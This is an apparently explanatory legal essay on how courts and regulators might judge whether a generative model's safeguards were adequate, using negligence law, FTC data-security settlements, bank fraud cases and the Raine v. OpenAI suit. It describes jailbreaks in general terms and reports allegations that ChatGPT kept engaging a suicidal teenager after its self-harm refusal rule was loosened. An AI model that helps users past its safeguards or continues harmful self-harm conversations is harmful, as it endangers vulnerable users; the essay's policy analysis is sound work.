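# How law can define an adequate safeguard for a generative model

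## The question, and the older law of reasonable care

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or code on request. Developers train it on very large collections of existing material, and it can then help with almost anything that material covers, including things nobody should get help with. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop harmful use, but some people write requests designed to get past them. When such a request succeeds and somebody is hurt, a judge, jury or regulator may have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate. No settled legal test exists for that decision, but there is a record of more than twenty years on a similar question, from cases in which hackers broke into a company and the company had to show that its security had been reasonable.

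A court in San Francisco already has the question about models before it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents sued that August, and Bloomberg Law called their suit the first of its kind against OpenAI (*OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Their argument about the safeguards rests largely on changes to OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. According to Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT at first refused outright to answer questions about self-harm. They allege that in May 2024, five days before launching a new model called GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to stay in such conversations and let users feel heard, while not encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, they say, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its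 list of disallowed content. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's own systems had marked 377 messages as self-harm content.

OpenAI's lawyers told the court that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, that it had pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI also argued Raine had deliberately worked around the safety filters and so broken the terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that the boy had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that it has safeguards for sensitive conversations and that the chats the family quoted need more context. The two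 sides therefore disagree on whether Raine got past the safeguards or the safeguards let the conversations through as OpenAI had set them to.

The litigation is still at an early stage. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court joined the Raine case with eleven others against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge took over (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). In August the court was still settling who would lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In an earlier suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, though, the judge let most of the family's claims go forward and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, Bloomberg Law reported.

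Raine was both the user who typed the prompts and the person who died. Lawyers who write about misuse usually consider harm to someone other than the user. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that releases a powerful model without checking how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage to strangers. The strangers never agreed to any terms of use and can't be blamed for the harm, so the remaining question is how good the safeguards had to be.

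### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that a developer adds to a model, or to the service around it, to stop harmful use. Most large services combine several. In refusal training, the developer follows the main training with further training on examples until the model declines certain requests. In screening, a separate program reads the user's input before the model answers it, or the model's output before it reaches the user, and blocks what looks harmful. Because the program is separate, it can still catch a harmful answer that a user has persuaded the model to give. In account monitoring, the company looks for patterns across a user's conversations, and can then warn the user, pass the matter to a human reviewer or close the account. Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the results. If OpenAI's systems did mark those 377 messages, its lawyers will find it harder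 to argue that the company could not have foreseen the danger.

Every one of these measures allows some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones. A filter strict enough to stop all dangerous questions about chemistry will also turn away chemistry students. Engineers call that a false refusal, and any legal test has to count it as a drawback.

A jailbreak, or adversarial prompt, is input written to make a model give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Most jailbreaks work on one request or a few, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole subject area, which makes it much more useful to criminals and a much greater concern for regulators. Harm can also occur without a jailbreak, when the model answers a plain question. The difference matters in court because a company that failed against a patient, skilled attacker has a better excuse than one whose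 model helped the first person who asked. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to measure where a given model falls between these two cases.

### Process, outcome and benchmark

A judge could assess whether a safeguard was adequate in different ways. Under a process test, the judge asks whether the company assessed the risks, tested the model and fixed any problems it found. Parents tend to judge a school trip to the beach this way. If the teachers checked the tides, brought enough adults and counted heads, they did their job, even if one child came home with a cut foot.

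Under an outcome test, a company is judged by what happened, or by the level of protection it reached, rather than by the steps it took. At a car's yearly inspection, for example, the inspector checks whether the brakes stop the wheels with enough force, regardless of how often the owner had them serviced.

Under a benchmark test, the judge compares the company with an outside measure, such as a published standard or the practice of similar firms. Similarly, a building inspector checks a stair rail against the height in the building code without asking whether a lower rail would have been safe enough in that house.

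Each of these tests has weaknesses. A company can pass a process test with extensive assessments even if any teenager can persuade its model to ignore its safeguards. An outcome test needs a target number and a reliable way to measure it, and it can punish a company that did everything anyone knew how to do. A benchmark is only as good as whoever wrote it, and it goes out of date. The Raine litigation already mixes these tests. The parents' account of the rule change is mostly about process, while OpenAI's hundred referrals are a sort of outcome, since they count the times a safeguard did something. That count is little evidence of adequacy until someone settles how often the safeguard should have done more.

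### Negligence

Common-law countries most often deal with this kind of problem through negligence law. Negligence is part of tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, and judges have made most of it case by case. Everybody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty applies even without a contract, and van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that it already covers the developers of the most capable models. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed the duty, fell short of it, and thereby caused a harm. The harm alone does not prove fault, since careful people also have accidents.

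Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, gave the idea of falling short its best-known form in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew was working on mooring lines in New York harbour when a barge, the *Anna C*, broke away with a cargo of flour on board. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and she sank. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. With him aboard, someone would have noticed the leak in time to save her. Hand had to decide whether her owner had been careless to leave her alone, and he said that the answer depended on the probability that she would break away (P), the size of the loss if she did (L), and the burden of an adequate precaution (B). Leaving out the precaution is careless when

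B < P × L

Hand put no figures into his formula. He reasoned that it was fair to expect an attendant on board the barge during working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges. He made the barge's owner bear part of the loss.

Suppose an attendant costs $20,000 a year, and an unattended barge has a one in ten chance each year of breaking loose and doing $500,000 of damage. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so an owner who does not hire an attendant is careless. If the chance is one in fifty, the expected loss is $10,000, and leaving the barge unattended is not careless. Both comparisons assume that the attendant would prevent every accident. If he would prevent only half, his pay should be compared with the expected loss he prevents. In the first case that is $25,000 a year, so he is still worth hiring.

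That last adjustment matters most for models because no safeguard stops every attack. A screening filter might cost a developer $2 million a year, including computing and the business lost through false refusals. If it lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, it averts $3 million of expected loss, and a careful developer installs it. If it lowers the chance only to 0.8 per cent, it averts $1 million, and under the formula the developer may do without it. The result then depends on a few tenths of a percentage point that nobody can observe directly. Storms and clumsy tugs cause harbour accidents at a fairly steady rate, but attackers read about a new filter and change their prompts.

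Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand conceded that the quantities in his formula mostly cannot be measured. Juries seldom see the formula, because judges ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. It is useful for identifying what the parties are arguing about. In the Raine case, one such issue is how much of a burden it would have been for OpenAI to keep the old refusal rule. The parents can argue that the burden would have been almost nothing, since the rule already existed. Someone defending the change could answer that a flat refusal has its own drawback, because it ends the conversation with a person in distress who might have stayed and taken the advice to get help. Deciding who is right requires evidence that the formula does not supply.

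Because costs and probabilities are hard to prove, lawyers turn to custom, meaning what others in the same trade do. Hand had considered custom in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and two of the barges sank. A station at Arlington had broadcast forecasts of the storm by radio, and other tugs that received them had taken shelter. The masters of these two tugs did not hear the forecasts because they had no working receivers. The owner could argue that most of the trade did without radios too.

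Hand still held the tugs at fault. A decent receiver cost little, worked reasonably well if the crew looked after it, and let a master learn of dangers he had no other way to see. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains the result as a comparison between the price of a receiver and the value of the lost cargo. On that reading, Hand was already using in 1932 the reasoning he set out in 1947. He thought a whole trade may be slow to take up a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". He did not strictly need to go that far, because there was no settled custom against radios. He noted himself that some owners had fitted them and others had not. Lawyers nonetheless take from the case the rule that custom is evidence of reasonable care, but the court has the last word on what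 reasonable care requires.

According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-minded industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, while complying with the applicable regulations is typically necessary to escape liability but does not guarantee it. A developer that skips a safeguard its competitors use therefore risks liability, and matching its competitors may not protect it. Kierans and colleagues build on this to argue that voluntary frameworks, such as the risk-management guidance from the US standards agency NIST, already have potential legal force through tort law. That seems plausible as a prediction, though they support it with general doctrine and no ruling against an AI developer. Custom is also a weaker guide here than it was for tugs. There were many tug owners along the coast, but only a handful of companies build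 the most capable models, and they change their safeguards from one release to the next, so their past practice is thin evidence of what a careful firm does now.

A developer can also argue that someone else did the harm. Courts now tend to let a defendant off if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, and to keep the defendant in the case if it was foreseeable. AI companies have publicly warned about misuse of their own products, so it is hard for them to argue that they couldn't foresee it. Van der Merwe and colleagues still expect the states to differ, because "foreseeable" can be read broadly or narrowly, and they note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that anyone could foresee. They also doubt that private suits will bring quick answers, because a victim may never learn that a model had any part in the crime, a final judgment can take years,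 and the great majority of viable claims settle before a court rules on anything.

### The Federal Trade Commission

A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In the United States, the most relevant one here is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 and which protects consumers and competition across most of the economy. No general federal statute specifies how well American companies must protect their customers' data, so the FTC relies on Section 5 of its founding act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases*, a study from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, describes how the agency has used this ban against companies with poor security.

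Under the test that Congress wrote into the statute in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. The balance of injury against benefit resembles Hand's formula, and it lets a company argue that a tighter safeguard would have done its users more harm than good. The words "likely to cause" let the agency act before anyone is hurt, which a plaintiff in negligence cannot do. In security cases the agency has rarely had trouble showing that consumers could not avoid the injury, because, as DFRLab points out, most consumers cannot audit a company's security. A ChatGPT user cannot inspect a filter either. Someone whom a stranger harms with a model's help is even less able to avoid the injury, although a company might object that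 this person is not its consumer.

The FTC's 1983 policy statement defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to them. Under this definition, a company's liability depends on whether it misleads consumers about its safeguards, however strong or weak they are. In security cases, the agency has acted against companies that promised "reasonable" or "industry-standard" protection and did not provide it. Such cases are easier to prove because the company has set its own benchmark, and the agency's first security cases were all of this type.

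A case begins with an investigation, usually private, in which FTC staff can demand documents and testimony. If the commissioners then have reason to believe that a company has broken the law, they vote to issue a complaint, which sets out the charges. Most companies settle by signing a consent order, a binding agreement in which they admit no liability but accept a list of requirements, typically for twenty years. In security cases, the requirements usually include a full programme for protecting data. A company that later breaks the order faces civil penalties, so the order has more force than the original charge.

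A company that contests an FTC complaint goes before an administrative law judge at the agency, who hears the evidence and issues a decision. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, the same body that voted for the complaint, and a company that loses there can go to a federal appeals court. The FTC can also skip its own judge and ask a federal district court for an injunction. Litigation is slow and expensive, and it keeps the company in the news for losing its customers' data.

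Few companies see much reason to litigate against the FTC, and their choice to settle has shaped the law as much as the statute has. A settled case produces a complaint listing what the agency thinks the company did wrong and an order listing what the company must now do, but no independent judge's opinion on whether the agency was right. From 2002 onward, the FTC built its data security standard almost entirely from these complaints and orders.

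## 2002 to 2014: the FTC builds a standard out of settlements

In October 1999 Microsoft launched Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with a single name and password. An add-on called Passport Wallet stored their credit card numbers for online shopping. Consumer groups complained about Passport to the FTC in July 2001, and Microsoft agreed to settle in August 2002.

In *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002), the FTC alleged that Microsoft had deceived customers by claiming that Passport achieved "a high level of Web Security" and was backed by "powerful online security technology." According to the FTC, the company lacked adequate procedures for preventing and detecting intrusions, checking for weak points and keeping the records needed for an investigation. The FTC did not allege that anyone had broken in. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, said of the settlement,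 "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act."

The FTC read the Microsoft advertisements it quoted, which never used the word "reasonable", as an implied promise that the company had taken measures "reasonable and appropriate under the circumstances", and alleged that it had not. This turned a general claim about security into a commitment to a legal standard that nobody had yet spelled out. The same reading could apply to a model developer that advertises strong safeguards.

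### The security programme

The FTC issued the final order in December 2002. Microsoft admitted no violation, but for twenty years it had to run a written security programme for Passport and similar services and make one or more employees accountable for it. It had to identify the serious risks to customers' information, including those from staff training, software design and the handling of attacks, and assess whether its existing safeguards were sufficient. It then had to put reasonable safeguards in place, regularly test or monitor the main ones, and revise the programme when the tests or a change in the business called for it. The programme had to suit Microsoft's size and complexity, the nature of its business and the sensitivity of the information.

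This is a process test, because Microsoft could comply by carrying out the steps, whatever happened to its customers' data. The order set no limit on successful intrusions and required no particular technology. Suppose two online shops under identical orders both carry out every step conscientiously, and a skilled intruder breaks into one of them. Neither shop has violated its order. A third shop that skips the risk assessment violates its order even if no intruder ever targets it.

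DFRLab calls this approach risk-based and sees a practical reason for it. The FTC would need specialised knowledge of a company's systems to list everything that would keep the company secure, and the list would probably go out of date during the twenty years.

One part of the order came closer to an outcome test. Within a year, and every two years after that, Microsoft had to obtain a report from an independent security professional certifying that the programme worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that customers' information was safe. The FTC left the assessor to decide how much assurance was reasonable by following the profession's accepted standards, so in practice the agency relied on the security profession for its benchmark.

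FTC supervision of Microsoft began with written reports. In March 2004 the FTC (2004) wrote to Microsoft's lawyer that its staff had reviewed two reports from the company and investigated possible violations of the order. Each violation could cost Microsoft $11,000, which mattered less to a company of its size than the duty to keep reporting to the FTC. Brad Smith, then Microsoft's general counsel, maintained that Passport had always had reasonable security and had suffered no breach. He also said that the FTC was "raising the bar for Microsoft and the industry", according to CRN's *Microsoft Ordered To Boost Passport Security, Privacy*.

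### Unfairness without a broken promise

Deception law applies only to companies that make some claim about their security, so a company could avoid it by making none. The FTC closed that gap with a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain with about 150 warehouse stores in the eastern United States and some 8 million members.

From late 2003, banks noticed that criminals were shopping with counterfeit cards. These carried magnetic-stripe data from cards that customers had used at BJ's, and the fraudulent purchases came to several million dollars. The FTC's *In the Matter of BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc* (2005) listed five failings. BJ's did not encrypt card data, and it kept the data in files that anyone could open with a well-known default user name and password. It did not use readily available tools to restrict wireless access to its store networks, and it had no sufficient means of detecting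 intruders. It also kept card data for up to 30 days longer than it needed to, which broke the banks' rules.

The FTC charged only that BJ's failings, taken together, were an unfair practice, and did not mention any promise by the company. The law firm Kelley Drye told its clients in *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* that this was the first case of its kind. BJ's accepted a security programme with outside audits every other year for twenty years. The FTC noted that BJ's also faced about $13 million in outstanding claims over the fraud.

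The law professor Eric Goldman found the settlement troubling in his blog post *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security* (2005), because he could not tell what BJ's had done wrong "except get caught" or how its practices differed from those of other retailers. Part of the answer is in the complaint, which alleged that BJ's broke the banks' rules on storing card data, an outside benchmark. His question remains unanswered for the other failings. Under *The T.J. Hooper* a whole trade can be careless, so BJ's could be at fault even if every retailer did the same, but the FTC did not argue this. It weighed injury against benefit in one sentence that repeated the words of the statute. It also did not say how the thieves got the data, alleging only that a hacker "could have used" the wireless connection. A judge would probably have asked for more on both points, but BJ's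 settled, so no judge had to rule on them.

### Forty-seven cases

Any one complaint leaves much unexplained, so readers have to work out the standard from many of them. DFRLab did this for the years 2002 to 2024, starting with 306 consumer-protection cases that the FTC's online library tags as concerning privacy and security. It kept the 47 cases in which the FTC relied on Section 5 alone and which involved either a weakness in a computer system or an outsider's break-in. This excluded cases about careless disposal, physical theft and dishonest insiders, as well as cases under special laws on children's or financial data.

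The researchers then read each complaint, sorted the alleged failings into categories, and checked their sorting with scripts that searched for keywords. They left out three complaints because each concerned one specific false claim, such as advertising a kind of encryption that the product did not have. All of the remaining 44 apply the word "reasonable" to security. The result is unanimous partly because the three excluded complaints did not depend on reasonableness, but it still shows that the FTC used one standard for clothing shops, software companies and camera makers.

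| Failing that the FTC alleged | Complaints (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Storing personal data without encryption | 20 |
| Leaving commonly known weaknesses open | 17 |
| Poor monitoring or control of access to the network | 14 |
| Inadequate staff training | 12 |
| Inadequate testing or auditing | 11 |
| Weak passwords | 10 |
| No adequate written security programme | 10 |
| Keeping data longer than necessary | 10 |
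| Giving staff access to data they did not need | 8 |
| Poor oversight of contractors | 8 |
| No process for outside reports of weaknesses | 5 |
| Late or missing software updates | 5 |
| No second login step beyond the password | 3 |

The counts are approximate. DFRLab gives seventeen complaints for commonly known weaknesses, but its note to that figure lists only fourteen companies. The counts also reflect which failings the FTC chose to pursue, and these may not be the most common ones. With a few dozen staff in its privacy division, the agency resolves only a few of these cases a year, so it has to pick ones that will teach other companies something. Even so, nearly all the failings in the table are basic. Nine of the complaints concern the same technique for extracting data through a website, which security experts were warning about by 1997.

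The FTC has also changed the list over time, both adding and dropping requirements. The second login step, usually a code on the user's phone, appears only in complaints from 2022 onward. Between 2008 and 2011 the FTC faulted four companies for not making people change their passwords regularly. Researchers later found that forced changes did not improve security, and in 2016, five years after its last such complaint, the FTC published a blog post urging organisations to rethink them. No complaint since then has included the item. A company that had copied the list in 2010 would have made its staff change passwords for years without improving security.

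Model safeguards are likely to have the same problem more often. An agency that names a particular filter or training method as a sign of reasonable care will need a quick way to withdraw that endorsement when attackers learn to defeat the safeguard.

### How the FTC argues that security was unreasonable

DFRLab found three recurring arguments in the complaints for calling a failing unreasonable. The FTC argues that the company should have foreseen the danger, because experts had warned of it or attackers had used it elsewhere, and that a remedy was available at little or no cost. In some later complaints, it adds that it had already described the failing in earlier cases.

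The case of the clothing company Guess is an early example of the arguments from foresight and cost. Its website fetched product details from a database that also held customers' card numbers. By typing certain characters into the address bar of an ordinary browser, a visitor could make the site fetch the card numbers instead. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language websites use to query databases. It resembles a jailbreak in that the attacker only supplies input, which makes the program reveal what it should withhold. In February 2002 a visitor used the method to read card numbers, although Guess had told customers that it kept their information in an "unreadable, encrypted format at all times".

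The FTC's *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc. and Guess.com, Inc* (2003) explains why Guess should have known about the risk. Experts had warned of such attacks since at least 1997, and at least one security organisation had published defences free of charge in 1998. Reports of successful attacks began in 2000, and the FTC dated Guess's exposure from October of that year. The complaint cites no earlier FTC case, and there were hardly any it could have cited. According to Netcraft's *US Regulators Probe Security Lapses at Retailers*, Jeremiah Jacks, the programmer who discovered the hole at Guess, found the same kind of hole at the pet-supply chain PetCo, which the FTC also pursued.

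Twenty years later, the FTC's *In the Matter of Drizly, LLC* combined all three arguments. In April 2018 Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, gave an executive access to its source code on GitHub, a code-sharing service, so that he could take part in a one-day programming event. Drizly never withdrew the access, although he didn't use it again. His account had no second login step, and he used its seven-character password elsewhere. In July 2020 an intruder logged in with details from an unrelated breach, found the keys to Drizly's cloud servers in the code, and used them to copy the records of 2.5 million customers. Drizly learned of the theft from media reports that its customers' accounts were for sale.

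The FTC argued that Drizly should have foreseen the breach. GitHub's own guidance and many public incidents since 2013 had shown the danger of storing keys with code. Drizly had also had an incident of its own in 2018, when an employee posted company keys in a personal GitHub account and outsiders used Drizly's servers to generate cryptocurrency until the company changed the keys. The FTC named three cheap measures: regular reviews of who had access, a second login step for everyone who could reach the code, and automatic scanning of the code for keys. It alleged that any of them would probably have prevented the breach. As an earlier case, it cited its 2018 complaint against the taxi company Uber, which described reused passwords, a missing second login step and exposed keys on GitHub.

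The FTC brought the case in January 2023 against Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, who had hired senior executives for finance, legal affairs and marketing but none for security. DFRLab reports that the settlement requires Rellas to set up a security programme at any company he runs in the following ten years that collects information on more than 25,000 people.

These arguments closely match Hand's formula. Warnings and earlier attacks are evidence of the probability of harm, and the price of the remedy is the burden. A past FTC case bears mainly on what the company should have known. In a document from early February 2014, the FTC described a similar test, which considers which risks were known or foreseeable and the costs and benefits of protections already on the market. A footnote added that the agency judges a company's claim to have reasonable security by the same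 standard. The question in most cases is therefore whether the security was reasonable, under either a deception or an unfairness theory.

The FTC put no probability on an attack in its complaints against Microsoft, Guess, BJ's or Drizly, and it hardly needed to, because almost any expected loss exceeds the burden of a remedy that is free or nearly free. This is also the main reason these cases offer limited guidance on models. SQL injection had a known, free defence that took nothing away from honest shoppers. No safeguard stops every jailbreak, and stricter ones turn away more legitimate users. The FTC's method works well against a developer that left out a cheap precaution known throughout the field, but these complaints don't show how to judge a developer that took the cheap precautions and then had to decide how much more to spend.

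### From stored data to products

The early cases involved companies that had failed to protect information on their own computers. In 2013 the FTC turned to companies whose products were insecure in customers' hands, a position closer to that of a model developer.

HTC America sold smartphones that ran Google's Android system along with HTC's own programs. An Android program needs the user's permission before it can switch on the microphone, read the phone's location or send text messages. HTC's programs already had such permissions and did not check where commands came from. Any other program on the phone could therefore use them to switch on the microphone without the user seeing a request. By customising the phones, HTC had opened a way around a safeguard that Google had built into Android. The FTC charged that HTC had not tested its software for weaknesses, had not trained its engineers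 adequately and had no process for handling outside reports of flaws. The FTC's business blog added that HTC did not respond when people warned it.

The FTC's order in *In the Matter of HTC America, Inc* (2013) keeps the structure of the Microsoft programme and extends it to devices. HTC had to assess the risk that somebody would misuse the phone's functions, as well as the risk to personal information. Its assessment had to cover product design, secure programming and testing, and how it handled outsiders' reports of weaknesses. Within thirty days it had to release fixes for the flaws that the FTC had listed. HTC did not have to find and fix flaws in other companies' software on its phones unless it had caused them by integrating, modifying or customising that software. A legal test for models will need a similar limit on responsibility, because many businesses build products on a model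 that another company trained.

TRENDnet, a company with about 80 employees, marketed its SecurView internet cameras for uses from home security to baby monitoring (FTC, 2014). Owners could choose whether viewers needed a password, but from April 2010 to February 2012 the setting did not work on twenty models, and anyone who knew the web address could watch the video. A hacker noticed this in January 2012 and posted the details online. Others then published links to nearly 700 live cameras, some of which showed babies asleep. TRENDnet learned of the problem three days after the hacker did, from a customer who had read the news.

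In its complaint against TRENDnet (*In the Matter of TRENDnet, Inc*), the FTC alleged that the company had not tested its software before release, for example by feeding it random or invalid data. It also alleged that TRENDnet had no process for following outside researchers' reports of weaknesses, although free tools for this were available. The FTC charged both deception, because the packaging promised security, and unfairness. According to DFRLab, the order required more specific testing than the HTC order did, including code reviews and trial attacks. In a later post on the agency's technology blog, FTC staff cited cases against D-Link, which makes routers and cameras, and Tapplock, which makes smart locks, as further examples of the need to test a product before release.

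The two duties that came out of these cases apply to model developers with little change. Trial attacks on software resemble the jailbreak attempts that developers now commission before a release. People outside a company often find jailbreaks first, and a developer that ignores their reports is doing what HTC did. But both duties concern process. The FTC told HTC and TRENDnet to test their products without specifying how a product had to perform in the tests before they could sell it.

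### Breaches and violations

On 31 January 2014 the FTC (2014) marked its fiftieth data security settlement with a short statement of its approach. Security must be reasonable given how much consumer information a company holds, how sensitive that information is, how large and complex the business is, and what the available tools cost. The agency described reasonable security as "a continuous process of assessing and addressing risks" and said it does not require perfection. The commissioners wrote that a breach alone does not prove that a company has broken the law.

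The Microsoft case had already established the converse, that a company can break the law without a breach. So although a breach usually prompts the legal question, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a violation. A model developer judged by the same approach would not be liable merely because a jailbreak had succeeded, and it could not defend weak safeguards by saying that nobody had yet been hurt.

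The point at which security becomes unreasonable is harder to find. In testimony to Congress around the same time, the FTC said that it looked at a company's practices as a whole, and that in every case it had challenged failures that were "multiple and systemic". This reassures a company that has made one mistake, but it makes the complaints hard to use as a checklist. The FTC typically introduces the failings with "among other things" and condemns them together. The complaint against BJ's listed five, and nobody outside the agency can tell whether a retailer with three of them would have escaped a complaint.

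### Settlements as a kind of common law

The objection to treating these settlements as law is that even a company with a strong defence may settle, no judge tests the facts, and the order binds only the company that signed it. *Start with Security*, the FTC's guide for businesses, acknowledges that the agency's more than 80 cases are settlements without court findings and that the specifics of each order apply only to the company involved. The guide still draws ten lessons from them for other businesses.

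Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, two American law professors, answered this objection in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). They argued that the settlements work in practice like common law, the judge-made law that also produced the negligence rules, because companies look to them to learn what the agency expects. DFRLab adopts their term, and its findings support them on several points. The wording of the Microsoft order persisted through later orders for well over a decade. The FTC has cited its own past cases, as it did against Drizly, and it revised its list when the evidence on passwords changed, much as courts revise a rule. In its note on BJ's, Kelley Drye told clients that the company had been "found to have violated" the FTC Act, although it had settled without any such finding. If lawyers made that mistake, their clients were probably treating the settlement as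 a ruling.

The FTC's settlements least resemble common law where they imposed duties that had little to do with the case in hand. In 2007 the FTC settled with Guidance Software, whose website was open to SQL injection, and ordered the company to supervise its contractors' security, although no contractor had caused the problem. That duty became standard in later orders. Adding general duties to a settlement with one company is closer to legislation than to the work of common-law judges, who decide the dispute before them. A federal appeals court later objected to orders of this breadth in a case brought by LabMD, a medical testing company.

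Common law also grows from cases that defendants win. When a court finds that a tug owner took enough care, other owners learn what is enough. The FTC's settlements describe only security it considered inadequate, so companies learn which omissions are dangerous but very little about how much security is enough. Solove and Hartzog are persuasive about how businesses and their lawyers behave, but the lack of examples of adequate security makes their argument less useful to a judge deciding whether a particular set of safeguards was sufficient.

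By September 2014 the FTC had brought 52 data-breach cases, and 50 of the companies had settled, according to an article by Glenn Lammi of the Washington Legal Foundation (reposted by Dissent, 2014, in *Education And Information Sharing*). LabMD and the hotel group Wyndham contested their cases.

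## 2012 to 2018: courts test the standard

Before an appeals court decided either company's case, two other appeals courts ruled on a similar question in cases that did not involve the FTC. In each, thieves had emptied a company's bank account over the internet, and the company and its bank disagreed about who should bear the loss. That depended on how good the bank's security had been. In the United States, a regional federal appeals court's rulings bind only the lower courts in its area, called a circuit, so no single court has settled the matter nationally.

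### A test for banks

The states already had a test for such disputes in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that states enact as their own law. Article 4A governs large electronic payments between businesses and banks. It dates from 1989, when businesses were wiring more than a trillion dollars a day and no comprehensive body of law covered the risks.

Under Article 4A, the bank by default bears the loss from any payment that its customer did not authorise. It can move the loss to the customer if they had agreed on a security procedure for checking payments, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith. A judge decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable by considering what the customer asked for, what the bank knew about the customer (including the usual size, type and frequency of its payments), which alternatives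 the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers generally use.

The drafters wrote in their official comments that the procedure need only be reasonable for the particular customer and bank, which they called a lower standard than the best available. They wanted banks to take sensible precautions without becoming insurers against fraud. They made banks responsible for offering a reasonable procedure because banks generally choose the procedures and can best judge how well they work. Model developers are in much the same position with their safeguards.

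The result is nearly all or nothing. If thieves take $400,000 and the procedure fails the test, the bank refunds the money with interest. If the procedure passes, the customer bears the whole loss unless it can prove that the thieves did not get in through its staff, its systems or information it controlled. A judge applying Article 4A has little room to divide the loss between the parties, as Judge Hand could with the *Anna C*, so a small difference in the quality of the security can decide who pays for everything.

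### Patco: a warning that nobody read

The First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012) involved a small builder and property developer in Sanford, Maine. Patco used online banking at Ocean Bank, a division of People's United, mainly to pay its staff. It made these payments on Fridays, from its own office computers and through a single internet address, and the largest was $36,634.74. Over a week in May 2009, thieves sent six payments totalling $588,851 from its account to people it had never paid before. They had one employee's password and the correct answers to her security questions. The bank blocked or recovered part of the money, leaving a loss of about $345,000.

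The bank had bought a system that could spot this kind of theft. It compared each payment with the customer's habits and gave it a risk score from 0 to 1,000, with anything above 750 considered high risk. Patco's payments had normally scored between 10 and 214. The first fraudulent one scored 790, with a note that it came from a very high-risk device, but nobody at the bank looked at the scores. The payment went through the next day, by which time the thieves had ordered a second one twice as large. Patco found out only because the thieves had got some account numbers wrong and the bank mailed notices of the returned payments to the home of one of Patco's principals.

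The only automatic effect of a high score was that the system asked the user security questions, and the bank had undermined this check. Until June 2008, the system also asked the questions for any payment above $100,000. The bank then lowered that threshold to $1, saying it wanted to catch small frauds. Patco's staff now had to type the answers every time they paid anyone, so a suspicious payment faced the same questions as an ordinary one. Criminals at the time commonly used keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. Because a keylogger could now collect the answers along with the password, a thief who had the password probably had the answers too.

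The trial judge ruled for the bank, and in July 2012 the appeals court reversed. Chief Judge Lynch wrote that the bank's failures together, rather than any single one, had made its security unreasonable. The bank had raised the risk of fraud. When its own system then warned of probable fraud, the bank neither checked the payments nor told the customer, though it could have done both.

Evidence about other banks supported this conclusion. Patco's expert testified that all her other clients using the same product reviewed suspicious payments by hand or had some other protection. By May 2009 many banks, including People's United, gave business customers tokens, small devices that produce a new password for each use. The bank also knew of the danger because it had already suffered at least two frauds in which the thieves knew the answers to the security questions. As early as 2005 the company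 that supplied the risk scoring had advised asking the questions only when something looked unusual. The court added that using the same $1 threshold for every customer ignored individual circumstances, which the statute requires judges to consider.

Federal bank regulators said in 2005 guidance that a password alone was inadequate for high-risk transactions. Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012), a law firm's note to its clients, notes that the bank lost the case even though the technology it had chosen fully complied with that guidance. The bank had bought an adequate product, then set it up and staffed it badly. A model developer would make the same mistake if its monitoring flagged dangerous conversations and nobody reviewed them.

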